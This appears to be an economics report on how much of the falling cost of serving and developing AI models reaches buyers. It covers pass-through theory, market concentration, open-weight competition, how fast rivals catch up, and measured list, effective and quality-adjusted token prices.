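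When marginal cost rises with output, the usual effect of competition can also reverse, so that a monopoly passes on more of a saving than a competitive industry. Suppose demand is a straight line with an elasticity of 2. If marginal cost is constant, a perfectly competitive industry passes on the whole saving and a monopoly passes on half. If marginal cost rises 1% for each 1% increase in output (η = 1), both pass on a third. If η is 2, the competitive industry passes on 20% and the monopoly 25%. Ritz explains that a more competitive industry produces more, so rising costs affect it more. As output approaches a fixed limit, η becomes very large and pass-through falls towards zero in any market.

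When chips are scarce, how much of a saving sellers pass on depends heavily on the kind of saving. Suppose that many small sellers together have only enough chips to serve 3 trillion tokens a day. Serving costs $4, but the price has to be $7 to keep demand at that level. If cheaper electricity cuts the cost by $2, the sellers still can't serve any more tokens, so the price stays at $7 and they keep the saving.

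If instead a better kernel halves the chip time per token, the same chips can serve 6 trillion tokens. The cost again falls to $2, but the price now falls to $4 as sellers try to fill their new capacity. Buyers save $3 from a $2 cost cut, unless the chips' owners raise their rents first. Ritz's result of almost zero pass-through at full capacity therefore applies to cheaper inputs, but not to software that gets more tokens out of each chip, which is the main way automated research cuts costs.

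### Cheaper research and new rivals

Cheaper research doesn't change the cost of serving a model, so none of the prices above would change at first. They can fall later if new competitors enter the market.

Suppose each developer spends $4 million a day on research, meaning the cost of building its model spread over the model's useful life. Serving costs $4 per million tokens. If two developers compete by choosing how much to sell, the price is $6 per million tokens. Each sells 2 trillion tokens a day at a margin of $2 per million, which earns it just enough to pay for its research. A third developer would reduce each developer's daily earnings to $2.25 million, which wouldn't cover research, so nobody else enters.

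Now automated research lowers the research cost to $1 million a day. At first the price stays at $6 and each developer makes a profit of $3 million a day. Those profits attract new developers until there are five. The price is then $5, and each developer sells 1 trillion tokens at a margin of $1, which just covers its research cost. Buyers gain $4.5 million a day.

When three more companies entered, profit fell by $6 million a day and buyers gained $4.5 million a day. The combined gain to sellers and buyers fell by $1.5 million a day because the new companies spend $3 million a day on research that the first two had already done, and the benefit of the extra tokens sold offsets only half of that.

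A smaller saving might have had no effect on the price. If the cost of research had fallen by a quarter, to $3 million a day, a third developer would still have lost money by entering, and the two existing ones would have kept the whole saving. The cost has to fall to $2.25 million a day before the third can enter and bring the price down to $5.50. Research costs may therefore fall for some time before buyers benefit, and prices may then fall in steps.

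Entry also increases the pass-through of a cut in serving costs. In the earlier example, two developers each spend $4 million a day on research. If the cost of serving falls from $4 to $2 for everyone, the price first falls to $4.67, and each developer earns $7.1 million a day before research costs, enough to attract a third. With three developers, the price falls to $4 and each breaks even again. The pass-through rate has risen from two thirds to 1. RBB Economics reports that, in a 1989 model by the economist Timothy Besley, the long-run rate with free entry is above 1 if σ is positive and below 1 if it is negative.

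These results depend on newcomers having access to the cheaper research. If the best AI researcher is a model that its developer keeps for internal use, only that developer's research gets cheaper and nobody new can afford to enter. If the developer sells access to the model, potential rivals can use it too. Developers may also respond to cheaper research by doing more of it, so their research bills may not fall.

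### How well the theory fits

Evidence from other industries only partly supports the theory. In *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy*, Bräuning, Fillat and Joaquim estimate an average pass-through of 0.7 one quarter after a cost shock. Pass-through was about 27% larger after a rise in industry concentration typical of the previous two decades. The straight-line example predicts the reverse, since two firms pass on less of a cost change than five firms do. A σ above 1 would make pass-through rise with concentration, and so could the rising marginal costs in Ritz's model.

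How much sellers pass on may also depend on whether costs rise or fall. Using retail checkout data, Burya and Mishra (2022) found that firms with larger market shares passed on less of a change in their own costs, and that prices responded more to cost increases than to cost cuts. The simple quantity-setting model predicts neither result. RBB Economics concluded from earlier studies that prices respond differently to increases and cuts only in the short run. If AI developers behave similarly, the price drop measured a few weeks after a cost cut will be smaller than the eventual drop.

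*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, October 2026) used a simulation to study how much of a cost cut AI providers pass on. Two programs acted as competing providers and learned to set prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score of how profitable each price has been in each situation and increasingly chooses the price with the highest score.

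Tadigotla varied how old each program's information about its rival's price was, how often the programs could change their own prices, whether costs fell, and whether the two firms were identical. There were 16 combinations, with 60 simulated markets in each. The programs trained for 150,000 rounds and then competed for 2,000 rounds with no further learning. In the markets with falling costs, the drop came halfway through those 2,000 rounds. For identical firms, the cost fell from 1.00 to 0.70.

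When the two firms were identical, had the freshest information and could change prices every round, their prices fell by 55.6% and 44.0% of the cost reduction. Ordinary theory predicts that, with Tadigotla's demand and costs, two firms would pass on about 94% if each chose its best response to the other and could set any price. Buyers were also worse off in all 16 combinations than if the firms had set best-response prices from the list available to the programs.

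The study's main purpose was to test whether old information makes slow repricing better or worse for buyers. It detected no effect, but the margin of error was about 6% of buyers' surplus in either direction, so a moderate effect is still possible.

The pass-through figures are weak evidence about actual developers. The programs could change prices only in steps of 0.15, half the cost reduction, and Tadigotla tested only one size of reduction for each firm. In 882 of the 960 markets, prices were still changing late in the test. Tadigotla chose the demand and cost figures instead of estimating them from market data, and warns that real providers are not known to use this kind of program. Real providers also sell several versions of their models at different prices, while each simulated firm had only one. The study shows that automated pricing can keep sellers from passing on part of a saving,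 even without any agreement between them, but it does not show that this happens in the AI market.

### Predicted pass-through by market structure

All prices below come from the straight-line example. Serving costs fall from $4 to $2 in every row except the last two, where only research gets cheaper.

| Market and type of saving | Formula | Price | Pass-through rate | Buyers' share of the gain |
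|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 1/(2 − σ) | $7 to $6 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Two quantity-setting firms, both save | 2/(3 − σ) | $6 to $4.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Two quantity-setting firms, one saves | 1/(3 − σ) | $6 to $5.33 | 0.33 | 37% |
| Two quantity-setting firms, both save and a third enters | – | $6 to $4 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Five quantity-setting firms, all save | 5/(6 − σ) | $5 to $3.33 | 0.83 | 71% |
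| Perfect competition, all save | 1 | $4 to $2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Identical products, price competition, one firm saves | 0 until a rival catches up | $4, unchanged | 0 | 0% |
| Many sellers at full capacity, cheaper electricity | 0 | $7, unchanged | 0 | 0% |
| Many sellers at full capacity, half the chip time per token | – | $7 to $4 | 1.50 | 82% |
| Two firms, cheaper research, no entry | – | $6, unchanged | Undefined | 0% |
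| Two firms become five after research gets cheaper | – | $6 to $5 | Undefined | 100% |

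## How competitive the market for AI models is

Which row of the theory fits AI depends on how many sellers there are and how quickly they can copy each other's cost savings. Market evidence can narrow the choice, although much of it comes from surveys and card payments.

### How many sellers there are in effect

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and n equal sellers score 10,000/n. Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the index for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the four largest developers' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

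A concentration index of 4,558 is equivalent to a market with 2.2 equal-sized sellers, and an index of 2,086 to one with 4.8. If demand were linear and firms competed by choosing quantities, the pass-through rate for a cost saving shared by all firms would have risen from 0.69 to 0.83.

That conclusion needs some caution, because Du's data section does not give a source for the market shares. A developer that sells many cheap tokens could have a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue. Du also calls the market "moderately concentrated", using a threshold for high concentration of 2,500, which the US antitrust agencies lowered to 1,800 in 2023. The market is still highly concentrated by the current standard.

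Other counts suggest fewer effective sellers. In a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models. That share alone puts the index for those customers at 3,136 (56 squared) or higher, equivalent to at most about three equal sellers. In an earlier survey of more than 150 technical leaders, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) named Anthropic as the new leader among corporate buyers. They work at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. The two surveys disagree about which company was ahead, but Tully and colleagues also found that spending was consolidating around a few closed models, which is unlikely in a market with dozens of equal rivals.

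Shares of the model market also don't show who controls access to customers. Athey and Scott Morton point out that established companies own many of the phone operating systems, office programs and online platforms through which people use AI. A new developer with a cheaper model may still struggle to reach office workers who use a word processor made by a competitor.

### Why users might receive most of the gain

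Garicano and Saa-Requejo first point out that language models lack network effects. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a company that sends text to a language model gains nothing from the model's other customers. They call switching models "a configuration change" and add that a company keeps any data it used to adapt a model.

Businesses seem to switch between AI companies. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which AI companies its US customers pay. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the lead in May with 41%, against 39% for OpenAI. Both that article and Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) report that OpenAI was catching up again by August. According to Begeek, companies readily change models depending on performance, price and restrictions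 on their data.

Many companies already pay more than one developer. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Those figures add up to about 140%, so at least roughly 40% of the companies must have used both. These companies can switch by sending the next task to the other model.

Changes in market share are still an imperfect measure of switching, because when total spending grows quickly, one developer can overtake another by winning more of the new customers, without anyone leaving. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% between September and October 2026. If market shares keep changing while spending grows this slowly, that will be stronger evidence that customers are switching. Even then, it would not show how many customers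 would leave after a price rise or where they would go, and the market-power term θ depends on both.

Households probably switch providers less. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) list user inertia among the forces that could make the market more concentrated. They note that a flat monthly subscription discourages people from signing up with a second provider, because they would pay the full fee however little they used it.

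Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that open-weight models limit prices. Nishball and colleagues reply that the limit is too high to matter. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, cost 95 cents per million tokens read and $4 per million written. That was less than a fifth of Claude Opus's list prices, yet they saw very little effect on what Anthropic could charge. PitchBook (2026) explains that such a large price difference can last because, if a cheap model fails more often, the staff time spent on its failures can cost more than the cheaper tokens save.

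Suppose a task costs $2 on a leading model, which fails 5% of the time, and 10 cents on an open-weight model, which fails 15% of the time.

| Staff cost of fixing a failure | Average cost, leading model | Average cost, open-weight model | Most the leader could charge per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2.25 | $0.85 | $0.60 |
| $50 | $4.50 | $7.60 | $5.10 |

Customers choose the open-weight model when mistakes are easy to fix and the leading model when mistakes are expensive, so both sides of the debate over how competitive the market is can cite customers who behave as they predict.

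The ceilings in the last column don't change when the leader's own serving cost falls, so a leader already charging the $5.10 ceiling for the expensive task has no reason to cut its price. If the open-weight model's failure rate falls from 15% to 10%, that ceiling drops to $2.60. Open-weight competition therefore passes on savings and improvements that reach the open-weight models, but does little to pass on a saving that only the leader has.

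DeepSeek's entry into reasoning models is a partial test of how competitive the market is. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, cost $15 per million tokens read. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its open-weight R1 for 55 cents. Du concludes that reasoning models had been expensive because of market power, not cost, though R1 may also have been cheaper to run, or DeepSeek may have accepted a loss. In the next quarter, the reasoning models in Du's sample again cost 23 times as much as the others, and some buyers kept paying more for better models despite the cheap alternative.

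### Why developers might keep it

In an analysis subtitled "The Shift To Model Labs", Nishball and colleagues argue that chip, power and memory companies captured the value of AI until 2025, and that model developers began to capture it once AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. As evidence that buyers pay for the best model, they report that most of Anthropic's volume moved from its mid-range model, Sonnet, to the more expensive Opus. Customers were also paying six times the normal Opus price for a faster version.

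Their own firm had spent on Claude at an annual rate of up to $10.95 million, and its token bill had reached about 30% of staff pay. That makes them well-informed but unusually keen customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo answer that the amount customers are willing to pay can exceed the price. If two developers sell equally good models and both can serve more customers, each can gain by undercutting the other, however valuable the models' work is.

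Nishball and colleagues doubt that there will be enough computing capacity. They mention that Anthropic had restricted its coding tool to subscriptions of $100 a month or more and blocked some outside software from using it, both signs of rationing. But automated research relieves the shortage when it produces better kernels, so the shortage will keep supporting margins only if demand grows faster than chips and software together can add capacity.

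PitchBook calls the price cuts of mid-2026 a "segmentation event dressed as a price war". Meta priced its model Muse Spark near or below cost, which it can afford because it earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic defended their premium tiers. If PitchBook is right, a sharp fall in the price of economy models is weak evidence of how much of their cost savings developers pass on to buyers of their best models.

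Custom integrations may also make it harder for customers to switch models. Changing the model setting takes a minute, but a company may have written instructions tailored to one model, connected it to internal systems and tested the results. Suppose the company spends $1 million a year on tokens and would have to spend $200,000 on retesting. For switching to save money, a rival would have to be more than 20% cheaper if the company expects to keep the new model for one year, or more than 10% cheaper if it expects to keep it for two. Frequent new releases shorten that period and so make each switch harder to justify.

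Some companies avoid this cost by buying finished applications. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that corporate customers were using more ready-made AI products, relative to tools they had built themselves, than a year earlier. The application maker then chooses the model and can test a replacement once for all its customers. This weakens the model developer's hold, though the application maker may keep part of the saving.

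Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that developers could gain a lasting advantage by learning from how people use their models. Google beat Microsoft in search partly because more searches improved its results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think coding could work the same way, but they expect the effect to be weaker where customers keep control of their data, and corporate contracts usually forbid developers from training on that data.

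### How long rivals take to catch up

The market quickly became more competitive in its first two years. Korinek and Vipra write that GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI's best model had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-placed developer's best on a given request. The market looked close to Bertrand competition, with prices barely covering the cost of serving the models.

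Gross margins above 70% at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that this description is out of date, at least for the best models. The leaderboard result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The model that rivals had passed was already 20 months old, and two models with almost even chances of winning a single exchange may still differ greatly on a task that takes hours. Entering the top group doesn't guarantee a profit either. PitchBook puts the annual losses of the business that includes xAI at more than $6 billion.

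Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. The smaller developers can find better algorithms themselves, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs.

Better algorithms probably don't close the gap between small developers and those with more compute. A shortage of compute does push small developers to find ways to use less, and DeepSeek has found several. But testing an idea takes compute too, and developers with plenty of it produced many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models.

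Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Even a rival that copies a method perfectly needs time to train a model with it, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

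Training on a leading model's outputs seems to help most. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Models trained this way can also do well on the tests they trained for and worse on others. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the method reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

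According to Epoch AI, the lag between the best open-weight models and the best models overall appears to have stayed roughly constant so far. But Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay cited a US government evaluation of a DeepSeek model as a sign that Chinese developers' own test results make their models look closer to American ones than they are.

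All of this evidence concerns what models can do. Pass-through often depends more on how long rivals take to match a company's cost of serving tokens, which nobody outside the companies can observe. A rival that trains on Claude's answers learns nothing about the kernels Anthropic used to produce them. But DeepSeek published some of its most useful efficiency methods, so every competitor could start work on them immediately.

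### What innovators have usually kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that producers captured only a tiny part of the social gains from new technology. The 2004 version of the paper put the innovators' share at about 2.2%.

Nordhaus looked for profits above the normal return on capital. When productivity grows faster, these profits should rise relative to output if innovators keep most of what they create, while prices should fall if competition passes the gains on to buyers. He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of a new gain, a share he called appropriability, and judged that this profit eroded by about 20% a year as others caught up.

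A simplified formula shows how the two numbers combine. Suppose an innovation is worth $1 a year to society forever. The innovator's profit starts at a fraction a of that and shrinks by a fraction e each year. Future money counts for less, at a discount rate r. The innovator's share of the total value is then:

share = a × r / (r + e)

With a discount rate of 9%, chosen to match Nordhaus's result, this gives 7% × 9/29, or 2.2%. Other values give very different shares.

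| Yearly erosion of profit | Innovator first keeps 7% | Innovator first keeps 30% | Innovator first keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 19% | 45% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 5.8% |

The last row describes an innovator whose rivals catch up completely after one year. A developer that kept 70% of a saving for that year would keep 5.8% of the saving's total value. If it kept all of the saving but rivals caught up in six months, it would keep about 4%. On these assumptions, AI developers whose rivals catch up quickly keep a small share of the total value, even though they may at first keep far more than 7%.

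The assumption that a saving lasts forever is weak. Some algorithms stay useful because later ones build on them, but a kernel written for one chip loses its value when that chip is no longer used. If a saving lasts only two years, a developer that keeps all of it for the first six months gets 27% of the total. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over a whole economy, so a few companies could have kept much more.

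Garicano and Saa-Requejo give a contrasting example, the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 EMI needed a rescue because, in their account, it had put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead. The "alchemist fallacy" in Nordhaus's title is the belief that an innovator will get rich because the innovation is valuable. An alchemist who could turn lead into gold would make a fortune only until everyone else could do it too. Nordhaus blamed this belief for the bubble in technology shares in the 1990s.

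### Whether automated research lengthens or shortens the lag

Some people who expect users to gain the most think self-improving AI will make developers' products nearly identical. Developers use similar chips and data, so if each has an AI system that keeps searching for better software, their software should end up about equally good, and customers will choose on price.

Developers' starting points are less similar than this argument requires. Google designs its own chips, and some developers have ten times as much compute as others. The argument also includes no date for convergence, and a developer could earn a great deal before then. If prices fell to the cost of serving, developers would have nothing left to pay for the next model. Some would have to stop, and the survivors could raise their prices. Korinek and Vipra similarly warn that as leading models become more expensive to develop,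 a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

They also describe the opposite possibility, an "intelligence feedback loop". The developer with the best internal model improves its next model faster, which gives it a better research tool and a larger lead. The loop continues only as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. Epoch AI expects something similar within a few years, because developers with more compute can run more copies of the best AI researchers. These developers could also keep their strongest models private, so rivals couldn't train on the outputs.

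The faster serving costs fall, the more a given lead in months is worth to the leader. Suppose the leader's serving cost halves every h months, its nearest rival is L months behind, and the two compete on price for identical products. The leader charges just under the rival's cost, so its gross margin is 1 − 2^(−L/h).

| Serving cost halves every | Rival's lag | Leader's gross margin |
|---|---|---|
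| 12 months | 6 months | 29% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 29% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 75% |

If automated research doubles everyone's pace, the lag has to halve to keep the leader's margin where it was. Users still gain from the faster pace. In the second row, prices fall to a sixteenth of their starting level in two years, compared with a quarter in the first. Each saving reaches buyers in full six months after the leader makes it, but by then the leader has a new one. The leader can therefore earn a 50% margin every year while keeping only a small share of the lasting gains.

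Under compounding, the leader's costs fall at a faster rate than before, while its rival's do not. Suppose both start with a serving cost of $6, and the leader's cost halves every six months while the rival's halves every twelve. After a year, the leader's cost is $1.50 and the rival's is $3, so the rival is six months behind. After two years, the costs are 38 cents and $1.50, and the rival is twelve months behind. If prices equal the rival's cost, they fall only as fast as that cost does, and the leader's margin rises from 50% after one year to 75% after two.

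Automated research can speed up copying as well as invention. Suppose a rival needs four months to figure out how a new method works and three months to train a model with it. AI researchers might cut the first step to one month, but they can't shorten the training run in the same way without more compute. The lag then falls from seven months to four. If the pace of progress also doubles, the leader's margin rises slightly, from 33% to 37%, because the lag has fallen by less than half. A better kernel needs no new training run, so rivals with good AI programmers might match it within weeks.

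The lag will therefore probably shorten for savings in code and persist or lengthen for advances that need large experiments. Much depends on whether rivals can use AI researchers nearly as good as the leader's. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, which would directly weaken the feedback loop. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, at a time when Google reported no acceleration. That difference might be the start of a compounding lead, but it covers only one year and could close again.

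For routine work that open-weight models do well, the closest theoretical case is perfect competition, in which firms pass on nearly all of a cost saving they share. The market for difficult work is better described as two to five firms that compete by choosing how much to supply. If demand is linear, a cost saving that only one of these firms has would at first lower prices by 17% to 33% of the saving. Once the other firms caught up, the total price reduction would be 67% to 83% of the saving.

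## Whether buyers are paying less

List, effective and quality-adjusted prices can move in different directions, and a customer who pays half as much per token might still pay more per completed task. An analyst therefore needs to measure the cost per task too, though any of these four measures can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| List price | Published dollars per million tokens | Buyers get discounts, or a better model arrives at the same price |
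| Effective price | Total spending ÷ total tokens | Buyers switch to other models or reuse more stored text |
| Quality-adjusted price | Price of a fixed level of performance | Buyers want more than that level, or the test is unlike their work |
| Cost per completed task | Tokens used × price per token ÷ success rate | Tasks get harder, or failures are expensive |

Suppose a company uses an AI model to fix software bugs, and the model's successor costs half as much per token. The successor uses more tokens on each bug and succeeds more often.

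| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Success rate | 80% | 90% |
| Cost per fixed bug | $1.25 | $1.67 |

The token price halved, but the cost of fixing a bug rose by a third. The new model is still cheaper overall if each failure wastes more than $3 of staff time, because it fails once for every nine bugs it fixes, while the old model fails once for every four. The formula assumes that the company notices failures and can try again.

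### List prices

The list price of a closed model, whose parameters are private, seldom changes after launch. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks and open-weight models' prices in 10.5%. A new version of a closed model also tended to launch at about the old version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

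Most list prices still weren't changing in late 2026. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a daily count for 374 paid models, 83% of which kept the same price all month. The others had 129 price cuts and 123 increases, and about half of these changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days. But the average price weighted by tokens was 39% lower in November than in October, according to *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two figures may cover different buyers, but if they describe the same market, either buyers moved to cheaper models, including new ones, or the few price cuts were on heavily used models.

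Du's longer series starts in June 2020 with GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents, a 600-fold fall. Du collected 62 such prices from developers' price pages, OpenRouter and industry reports, and fitted a constant percentage decline to each of three tiers.

| Tier, by input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Yearly fall | Price variation the trend explains |
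|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid-range, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

The trends fit the data poorly, and defining tiers by price distorts them further. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship tier, so that tier's prices can never fall below $5. Du's typical mid-range path starts with GPT-4 at $30, a flagship by Du's own definition. The table is fair evidence that the prices of expensive models have followed no steady trend, but it doesn't show how quickly the price of a flagship's abilities falls once cheaper models can match them.

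### What businesses pay per token

Ramp, the expense-software company, publishes an index of what US businesses pay for AI. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the effective price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reported in November that the average price had dropped 21% in the latest month, but did not give the new price in dollars.

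It is clearer that the average price fell than how far it fell. Ramp's guide to token costs puts the average at 72 cents in April 2026, which would mean almost all of the fall happened within a month of the peak, unless Ramp calculates the two averages differently. The index also probably reflects a small group of heavy users, since Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers.

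A model with a higher list price can have a lower effective price. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6's list prices for reading and writing averaged $15 per million tokens, compared with $10 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. But the businesses that Ramp tracked in April paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Opus 4.6 and $2.31 for GPT-4o.

Stored text is a likely reason. Opus 4.7 costs $5 for new text and 50 cents for stored text, so a customer's average price for reading falls from $2.75 to 95 cents when its stored share rises from 50% to 90%. Anthropic hasn't changed any price in this case, and the customer's total bill may have risen, because a model working on a long task rereads the same text many times.

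On OpenRouter, the effective price fell much further. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the week of 5 January 2026 with the week of 16 November. In the later week, customers bought 44 times as many tokens and spent 7.6 times as much, so the average price per token was 83% lower. These figures leave out free models, subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from developers, according to CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026).

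Dividing spending by tokens is a useful check on such claims. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) gives a price fall of 43%, but also says that token use by Ramp's customers rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold. Those two multiples imply that spending per token fell 58%, so the 43% must come from another period or another calculation.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

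Demirer and colleagues found that the average price on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025. Throughout the year, buyers paid about $1 per million tokens read by a model and between $2 and $4 per million written. But by the end of the year the median token came from a better model, one that scored 0.44 on a combined benchmark index, up from 0.30 in January, so buyers were getting higher quality for about the same price. Meanwhile, the cheapest model at GPT-4's level had become about 1,000 times cheaper in two years.

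Earlier estimates also showed steep falls. Epoch AI calculated that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the pace varied from about 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task and the performance level. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites two later estimates. MIT researchers estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimated that the cost per task at fixed performance falls about 13-fold.

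Few buyers see their bills fall that fast. These series follow the cheapest model that reaches an old score, which is often an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same score, but they accounted for only about 25% of tokens in December 2025. Buyers may know of weaknesses that benchmarks miss, or distrust unfamiliar suppliers.

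In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper for a US National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) approach the question as national statisticians would. They argue that separate price indexes for chips and software would miss gains that come from the two working together, so they measure the price of what the best deployed models deliver, whichever part of the system improved.

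They took the launch prices of 21 leading models from five developers between March 2023 and March 2026, and averaged each model's input and output price. To adjust for capability, they divided that average by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. List prices trended down by 24.5% a year, and capability-adjusted prices by 38.5%. With so few models, the margins of error are wide. The first figure could be anywhere from a 46% fall to a 6% rise, and the second anywhere from a 56% fall to a 14% fall.

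The adjustment also depends on where the capability index sets its zero, which is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so dividing by the score makes GPT-5 count as 15% more capable. If the scores were 30 and 50 instead, the gap would be the same, but GPT-5 would count as 67% more capable and the adjusted price would fall faster.

The index also depends on how models were chosen and weighted. Bontadini and colleagues gave six expensive launches a quarter of the normal weight because they thought competition soon pushed the market price lower. They left out DeepSeek's R1 because they saw its very low price as a newcomer's strategy. Both choices help show the underlying trend in leading developers' prices, but they make the index less useful for studying pass-through, since price cuts by new competitors are one of the main ways savings reach buyers. The summary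 figures are also less reliable than the trends. The paper reports the price falling from $45 to $21 before adjustment and to about $8 after it, but the two end points seem to come from different models.

The fall of 38.5% a year is smaller than the MIT estimate, which amounts to 80% to 90% a year, but the two figures apply to different buyers. A company that needs only last year's quality can switch to the cheapest model that provides it. If a company always buys the newest leading model, it gets more capability for its money each year, but its price per token falls far more slowly.

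### More expensive flagships and longer tasks

For part of 2026, the most expensive models got more expensive. Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched its best model, Fable 5, at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship Gemini rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Opus stayed at $25 through versions 4.6, 4.7 and 5, so customers who kept buying it got a better model at the same price.

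Some of these prices may have come down in the autumn. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026) is weak evidence because it consists of two AI-written summaries of a TechCrunch article. According to one summary, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices roughly in half. The other mentions price cuts for GPT-6 and Opus 5.5.

The number of tokens per task has also grown. Dubach reports that Claude Opus 5.5, at its maximum effort setting, generated 218 million tokens on a set of benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, almost three times as many as the median model. Each task cost about $10. At the low effort setting, it generated about a tenth as many tokens, so the choice of setting can affect a buyer's costs more than a price cut.

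Epoch AI says that harder tasks often need more steps, and that further training doesn't seem to let a model take more steps at once. The extra steps use more tokens, which add to the cost of serving each task.

The MIT researchers whom Dubach cites found that the cost of running the newest leading models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year. At the low end of each of their ranges, a buyer who paid $1 for a task on the best model could, a year later, pay 20 cents for an equally good result from the cheapest model capable of it, or $3 for a better result from the new best model.

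### Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

Fortune (2026) reported that token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees this as an example of the "Jevons paradox". In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines began to use it more efficiently.

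The paradox requires an elasticity of demand above 1. Demirer and colleagues are among the few who have tried to measure that elasticity. They copied daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website, with full coverage from January 2025. They added Microsoft's records of which models companies used on its Azure cloud service between July 2023 and June 2025.

The same data show that sellers entered the market quickly. Between January and December 2025, the number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies making them rose from 43 to 85. The number of companies hosting models grew from 27 in late 2024 to 90. Most of the newcomers made or hosted open-weight models, while the number of closed-model developers stayed at 10 from April onwards. Some open-weight models each had more than 20 hosts.

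That made a useful comparison possible, because the hosts of an open-weight model sell the same product at different prices. Demirer and colleagues related each host's daily tokens to its price:

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum prompt length + fixed effects

β is the elasticity with a minus sign. The fixed effects remove differences that have nothing to do with price, such as one model being better than another.

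| Comparison | β |
|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | −0.55 |
| Hosts of the same model | −1.08 |
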